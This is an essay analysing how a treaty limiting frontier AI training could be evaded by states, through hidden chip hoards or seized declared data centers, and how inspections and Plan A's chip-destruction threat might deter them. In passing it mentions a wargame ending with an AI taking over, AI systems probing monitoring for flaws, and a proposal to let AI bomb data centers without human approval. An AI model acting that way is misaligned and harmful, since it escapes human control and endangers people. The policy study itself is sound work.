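The first number in parentheses is an H100's top speed in 8-bit operations per second, the second is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and the last two convert 740 days into seconds. If all these chips were in one place, they would draw about 32 megawatts, as much power as 26,000 American homes. Parshall expects a facility of that size to be easy to find by satellite.

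Finding the hoard after two years would be too late if it were larger. At Parshall's assumed speed, a 10^27 FLOP training run takes about 14.6 million days divided by the number of chips. A hoard of 100,000 H100s, which Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, would finish the run in under five months. Inspectors who found it after two years could only prevent further use of the chips, because the model would have existed for more than a year and a half.

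A larger hoard also gives inspectors more to find. If a state doubles its number of hidden sites, it halves the length of the training run but doubles the chance that any one inspection finds a site. With random inspections at a steady rate, the total chance of discovery stays about the same. Better algorithms shorten the run without adding sites, so they lower that chance. If inspections had a 95 percent chance of catching a run before it finished, a state that waited four years, until it needed only a fifth as much computing, would face a chance of about 45 percent.

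Inspectors could compensate by visiting more sites. Parshall estimates that in the United States they would need 77 random visits a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding a 10^27 FLOP run within two years, if the evader divided it among 12 sites. For a 10^26 FLOP run at a single site, they would need 329 visits a year. If algorithms became 50 percent more efficient each year, it would take less than six years before the smaller run could produce a model as capable as the larger run's. Both estimates assume that the chips are running. Chips in storage use no electricity, so inspectors cannot find them by monitoring the power grid before training begins.

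### Chips missing when the treaty begins

Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by finding every chip at the start. But an incomplete first count could cause problems for the treaty for years, as North Korea's incomplete declaration of its plutonium did.

The count would probably be incomplete. Epoch AI has not traced roughly 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributes about 1.1 million of these to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even after further tracing, about a million might remain unaccounted for.

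A 10^27 FLOP run would need only 20,000 chips, which is 2 percent of that million and about 0.1 percent of the world total. Investigators could therefore trace 99.9 percent of all chips and still miss enough for one large covert run.

Most of the missing chips are probably doing ordinary work for small companies or are already broken. The draft agreement would treat a broken chip as a working one until officials certified its destruction. That rule would help account for chips that failed after the treaty began, but an owner who threw chips away before then might have no way to prove it. Some chips could therefore remain unaccounted for even if every government were honest, and rivals might suspect each other of hiding them.

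Governments might also be dishonest. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips before it takes effect, and may refuse to let inspectors count the chips in military data centers. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret government facilities probably did not exist, but that this could change as governments recognized AI's strategic importance.

Larger hidden facilities are easier for inspectors to find. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment usually stands out in satellite images. With 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. With 100, the whole facility fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

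There are also far more small facilities to check. Researchers estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A tenth of a megawatt is enough to run about 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much power. Sales records, spies and tips from workers can help, but smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

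### Would waiting solve the problem?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as algorithms improve. As the treaty lowered its limits to keep up, inspectors would have to search for smaller stocks, which are harder to find. They could monitor declared chips much as before, because they would already know where those chips were.

Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. The top of that range looks like an outlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three estimates, all between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year.

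A state would need 20,000 H100s today to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in two years. The next table shows how long algorithms would have to improve before a smaller stock could train an equally capable model in the same time.

| Chips needed | At 1.5-fold progress a year | At 3-fold | At 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7 years | 8 months | 2 months |
| 1,000 | 7.4 years | 2.7 years | 9 months |
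| 100 | 13 years | 4.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 16 | 18 years | 6.5 years | 1.7 years |

The lower rows are speculative. Algorithms might run into limits long before 16 chips could do the work of 20,000, and a small cluster might not have enough memory for the model. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. At the 50 percent a year expected under a treaty, that much progress would take almost five years.

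Chip failures would not offset this progress unless the research ban worked very well. If 9 percent of a running hoard failed each year while algorithms improved 50 percent, the hoard's absolute value would still grow by about 37 percent a year. Algorithmic progress would have to stay below roughly 10 percent a year for the hoard to become less capable. If the chips were in storage and only 1 percent failed each year, algorithmic progress would have to stay below about 1 percent.

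The longer the chips stayed hidden, the more time investigators would have to trace old sales, interview technicians and offer rewards to whistleblowers, and the more likely an insider would be to talk. If a hoard had a 5 percent chance of exposure each year, it would have about a 40 percent chance of being found within ten years. Over the same period, algorithmic progress of 50 percent a year would make its chips about 58 times as capable, before accounting for chip failures.

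Investigators have good reason to start before the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues want governments to begin tracking large clusters and gathering intelligence on other countries' chips in advance. The world's computing power recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, if investigators kept losing track of the same share of it, a million untracked chips would grow to the equivalent of 2.6 million after one more year of delay.

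## Fast breakout using declared data centers

A state can break out with its declared chips instead of hiding others. Declared chips stay modern because customers pay for new ones, but inspectors know where they are, so the state has to finish before other states notice and stop it.

### What the state gains and gives up

To keep its share of the world's computing power, a secret hoarder of chips would have to keep expanding its stock. The leading AI companies already expand at least that fast in the open. A government that takes over such a company's data centers gets current chips, along with the power supply, spare parts and technicians that keep them running. These data centers operate every day, unlike the Soviet Union's standby weapons plants, which also relied on civilian industry but sat mostly idle.

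Breaking out is also cheaper than hoarding. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would have rented for about $190 million at October 2026 rates. Keeping 200,000 H100s idle in a hoard would forgo that much rent in about two weeks.

Scher and colleagues propose a production cap in their draft agreement, partly to prevent a rapid breakout. The cap could slow the replacement of declared chips, which would then age, but everyone else's chips would age too.

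A government that used its declared data centers this way would give up secrecy. Under the same draft, inspectors might need to be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. They would monitor the chips continuously, perhaps with resident staff, tamper-proof cameras and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. A cloud company's customers would probably also notice if their government suddenly took a million of its chips.

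### How long the training run would take

For a single training run,

breakout time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × speed of each × utilization).

Utilization is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice. At 989 trillion operations per second (with 16-bit numbers) and 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s would complete 10^26 FLOP in

10^26 / (100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds,

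or about 29 days.

| H100-equivalents seized | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 146 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 293 days |
| 1 million | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10 million | 7 hours | 3 days |

Using 8-bit numbers, as Parshall assumes in his estimates for covert training, would halve these times. At the speeds in the table, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could complete 10^27 FLOP in 17 days.

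The times in the lower rows are too short, because chips in different data centers exchange data slowly and would spend more time waiting. If utilization fell to 10 percent, a million chips would need 12 days instead of three to perform 10^26 FLOP.

The formula also leaves out the work before and after the run. Engineers have to collect data, write the training code and test it on a smaller scale, though they can do some of this lawfully in advance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers who expect an agreement to expire could spend its last months preparing to expand, and a government planning a breakout could do the same. Scher and colleagues' draft would make this harder, because inspectors would review the code and data for every medium-sized run.

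A breakout estimate that covers only the main training run leaves out the further training developers usually do so that a model can follow instructions or carry out long tasks. It also leaves out the chance that the first attempt might fail. Estimates of Iran's breakout time similarly usually leave out the time needed to build the weapon.

But a state might not need a new training run. If existing models can do useful AI research, it could seize chips to run many more copies of them. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would find this much harder to detect than training. In 2025 they wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI research substantially, but models have improved a great deal since then.

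All of this has to take less time than the other side's response:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act.

If inspectors visited once a month, a million H100s could finish a 10^27 FLOP run between two visits. Deciding how to respond can take even longer. American officials, for example, blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after they first became suspicious of it.

### Plan A and the threat to destroy chips

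In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed plan for deterring such a breakout. Its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, Washington and Beijing strike a deal in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They halt development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

Manufacturers would send new chips only to licensed customers, and both countries would audit the process. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that investigators could also find 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because giant data centers are hard to hide and manufacturers keep sales records.

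Plan A lets the world's computing power keep growing, whereas Scher and colleagues would allow only modest growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explained why in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July. He said more chips would let the economy grow quickly without smarter models, and would let developers use safer methods that need, say, ten times as much computing.

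The extra chips make a later breakout faster. In Kokotajlo's example, a country is one year away from superintelligence in 2029. By 2033, with many more chips, it might be only a month away.

Plan A addresses this risk with "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each country could destroy the other's new data centers. Chips built after the deal would stop working unless the rival country regularly sent them a code. The countries would also build their new data centers abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war. Kokotajlo expects the staff would wreck the chips rather than let an enemy capture them. If the deal collapsed, both countries would be left with roughly the computing power they had before it.

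To speed up detection, data centers that do AI research would publish logs of their work in real time. Kokotajlo prefers this to periodic audits because developers could do a lot in a month between visits, or disguise dangerous training as harmless research. He thinks this degree of openness is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

### The dry-tinder objection

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder piling up in a city while its people hold back a fire. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calculates that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion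 about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 (365 / 5^2 days) and less than a day in 2040 (365 / 5^4 days).

These times depend heavily on how much extra computing speeds up research. Gan assumes that research speeds up only with the square root of computing power:

| Growth in computing power | If each tenfold increase makes research 5 times as fast | If research speed follows the square root |
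|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1 year |
| 100-fold (2033) | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 10,000-fold (2040) | 14 hours | 4 days |

Even the slower estimate for 2040 leaves less time than most governments would need to agree on a response.

Algorithms, as well as chips, could make a breakout fast. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that broke out could adopt all the banned ones almost immediately. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to attempt a breakout. Each government might then be tempted to break out first, for fear that another was about to.

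Davidson doubts that the threat to destroy chips would prevent a fast breakout. Detection might take several days, particularly if the cheater used millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring. The cheater could also copy its new model to another location before losing the data centers. It might secretly disable the shutdown codes and fly in troops to defend the buildings. Davidson suggests barring each country's forces from the area around its own data centers, but a third power complicates the scheme. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centers, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

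His main concern is that governments would not carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack because the victim would retaliate. Under Plan A, a country that punished a cheater would lose its own data centers in return, so the fear of retaliation would protect the cheater. The punishing country might also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, because the cheater could otherwise use them to rebuild quickly. By then, these factories and robots might make up most of the economy.

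The choice can be written as a simple inequality. Destroying the cheater's chips is worthwhile only if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the breakout would otherwise succeed, *L* is the loss if it did, *r* is the share of that loss that destruction would prevent, and *C* is the cost of losing one's own chips. Suppose *C* is a tenth of *L*, and destruction would prevent only half the loss because the cheater has already copied its model. The government should then act if it thinks the breakout has more than a 20 percent chance of success. If dependence on AI raised *C* to half of *L*, acting would not be worthwhile even if the breakout were certain to succeed.

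How much the tinder matters depends on what would happen without a treaty. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly be fatal anyway, a faster one is hardly worse. Davidson is more concerned that a shortage of chips might otherwise have prevented the explosion, in which case Plan A could create a new danger.

### How the authors answer

Kokotajlo agrees that destroying the chips would be extremely expensive, and told 80,000 Hours that the expense is deliberate. If it were cheap, governments might do it over a tariff. The expense means they would do it only when something frightened them even more than the economic damage, and would handle smaller disputes through ordinary diplomacy.

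He also accepts that governments might allow a breakout if they thought it was probably safe. He thinks this would still be better than today's race, because researchers would have had several more years to study the risks. His greatest concern about the plan is that regulators will approve something that turns out to be dangerous.

This reply works better for an open disagreement about safety than for deliberate cheating. A cheater would try to make its work look moderately safe for as long as possible. If Davidson's time estimates are right, a few days of doubt would be enough.

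The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop games in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. About ten started from a version of Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in one of them, countries limited computing for several years without knowing much about how developers used it, and made little progress on safety. A new administration then lifted the limits, developers raced to superintelligence, and the AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two games ending this way. The games are weak evidence about real governments because they reflect what players find plausible, but they show that a country could openly start a breakout after an election, even if it had no plan to cheat when it signed the treaty.

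Gan models a different part of the plan, the cost of monitoring. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. In Gan's main example, computing power doubles every six months, and the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is worth its cost to both countries only until month 18.9 of a pause. Halving the cost extends this to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

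The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because computing in the Plan A scenario grows by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034, compared with 4 in Gan's example. But Plan A also lets China catch up in chips and algorithms. In Gan's model, a country that is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as many chips as the leader. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

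### Combining a small hoard with seized chips

A state could also use hidden and declared chips together. It would secretly develop a better model or training method on its hidden chips, then seize part of its declared data centers to use it on a large scale. The hidden chips could be old because they would only have to support the research. Inspectors watching the declared chips would see nothing unusual until the seizure.

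In one branch of the Plan A scenario, China runs a covert project on about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million. If the project seized 3 percent of the world's chips, its computing power would rise 13-fold. The gain would be far larger later, because once the world's computing power had grown 100-fold, 1 percent of the declared chips would equal all the computing power the world had at the beginning.

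Critics who would rather dismantle the chip industry see this as a serious weakness. A secret model smarter than any public one could help plan the seizure, and data centers and robot factories would already be there for it to use. If they weren't, the model's owner would first have to build an industry that other states could see and bomb.

Kokotajlo draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He worries more about a covert project if everyone else has stopped, because it can then take as long as it needs. Under Plan A, the public projects could move just fast enough to stay ahead of it. He adds that if a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, the public projects could probably do it in a few months.

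That comparison assumes the public projects are free to continue. The pause from 2035 to 2040 would stop them, and a covert project could then overtake them unless governments ended the pause early. Faster progress by the public projects also helps the covert project, which can copy what they publish, as Kokotajlo acknowledges.

Fear might lead governments to agree on a stricter limit on AI without removing the temptation to exceed it, because each country may still gain an advantage from AI more powerful than would be best for the world as a whole. Some people doubt that either government would break such a treaty, since a leadership frightened enough to sign it should also fear its own secret AI. But in three or four of the AI Futures Project's games, the players agreed to shut down most AI development, and the United States, China or both then ran covert projects on smuggled chips. The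 games ended before anyone found out whether the projects would succeed, so they are evidence only about the temptation to cheat.

### Fewer chips

Halving the number of declared chips doubles the time a state needs for a given training run. Davidson therefore suggests reversing Plan A by banning new chips and factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, countries would need time to build before they could race at full speed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, and 12 months as the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data center. Governments could also add chips later if necessary, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips their economies had come to depend on.

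Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative". His main objection is that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Better software would also spread to covert projects and make old hidden chips more capable. Forethought suggests favoring algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or special hardware, so that a covert project would gain little from stealing them.

Reducing the number of declared chips also makes hidden ones more important. A hoard of 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.5 percent of a world total of 20 million. If a treaty reduced the declared stock to one million, the same hoard would be about 9 percent of the total.

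The most extreme version would eliminate AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then take a decade or more to build what it needed and would have trouble hiding the work. They decided against this option because they think inspectors can track chips and check how owners use them, so the longer breakout time is not clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI. Letting countries keep chips under supervision also gives them a reason to join.

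That judgment depends on inspectors detecting a violation quickly and governments acting on it. Where inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch it off and let them verify that it stays off. This delays a breakout much less than destroying the chips would, because the owner can switch them on again.

### Closer inspection and faster responses

Scher and colleagues propose moving chips into fewer, monitored facilities. This would not slow a training run, and it may even help a cheater by putting many chips in the same place. But inspectors would probably notice the run sooner, and other states would have fewer buildings to disable.

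Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections than answering users' requests. A data center with only slow cables could still serve customers, but its owner would have to rewire it before a large training run, which would take time and be easy to see. The limit would not stop a state that only wanted to run more copies of an existing model.

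Other states can respond to a breakout by destroying chips or by resuming their own development. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements in which inspectors or devices verify how each side uses its chips with agreements in which the chips themselves block forbidden work. If a cheater secretly learns to bypass the blocks, its rival may need a long time to unlock its own chips, and the cheater's lead grows. Verification therefore seems more stable in most cases. The exception is a breakout that could quickly cause a catastrophe or win a decisive advantage, because even a rival free to resume its own work would be too late.

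Davidson's times for 2040 fall into that category. He suggests that governments might eventually have to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable but also make false alarms far more dangerous. A system with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year would have almost a 10 percent chance of at least one in a decade, and a single mistake could destroy much of the world economy.
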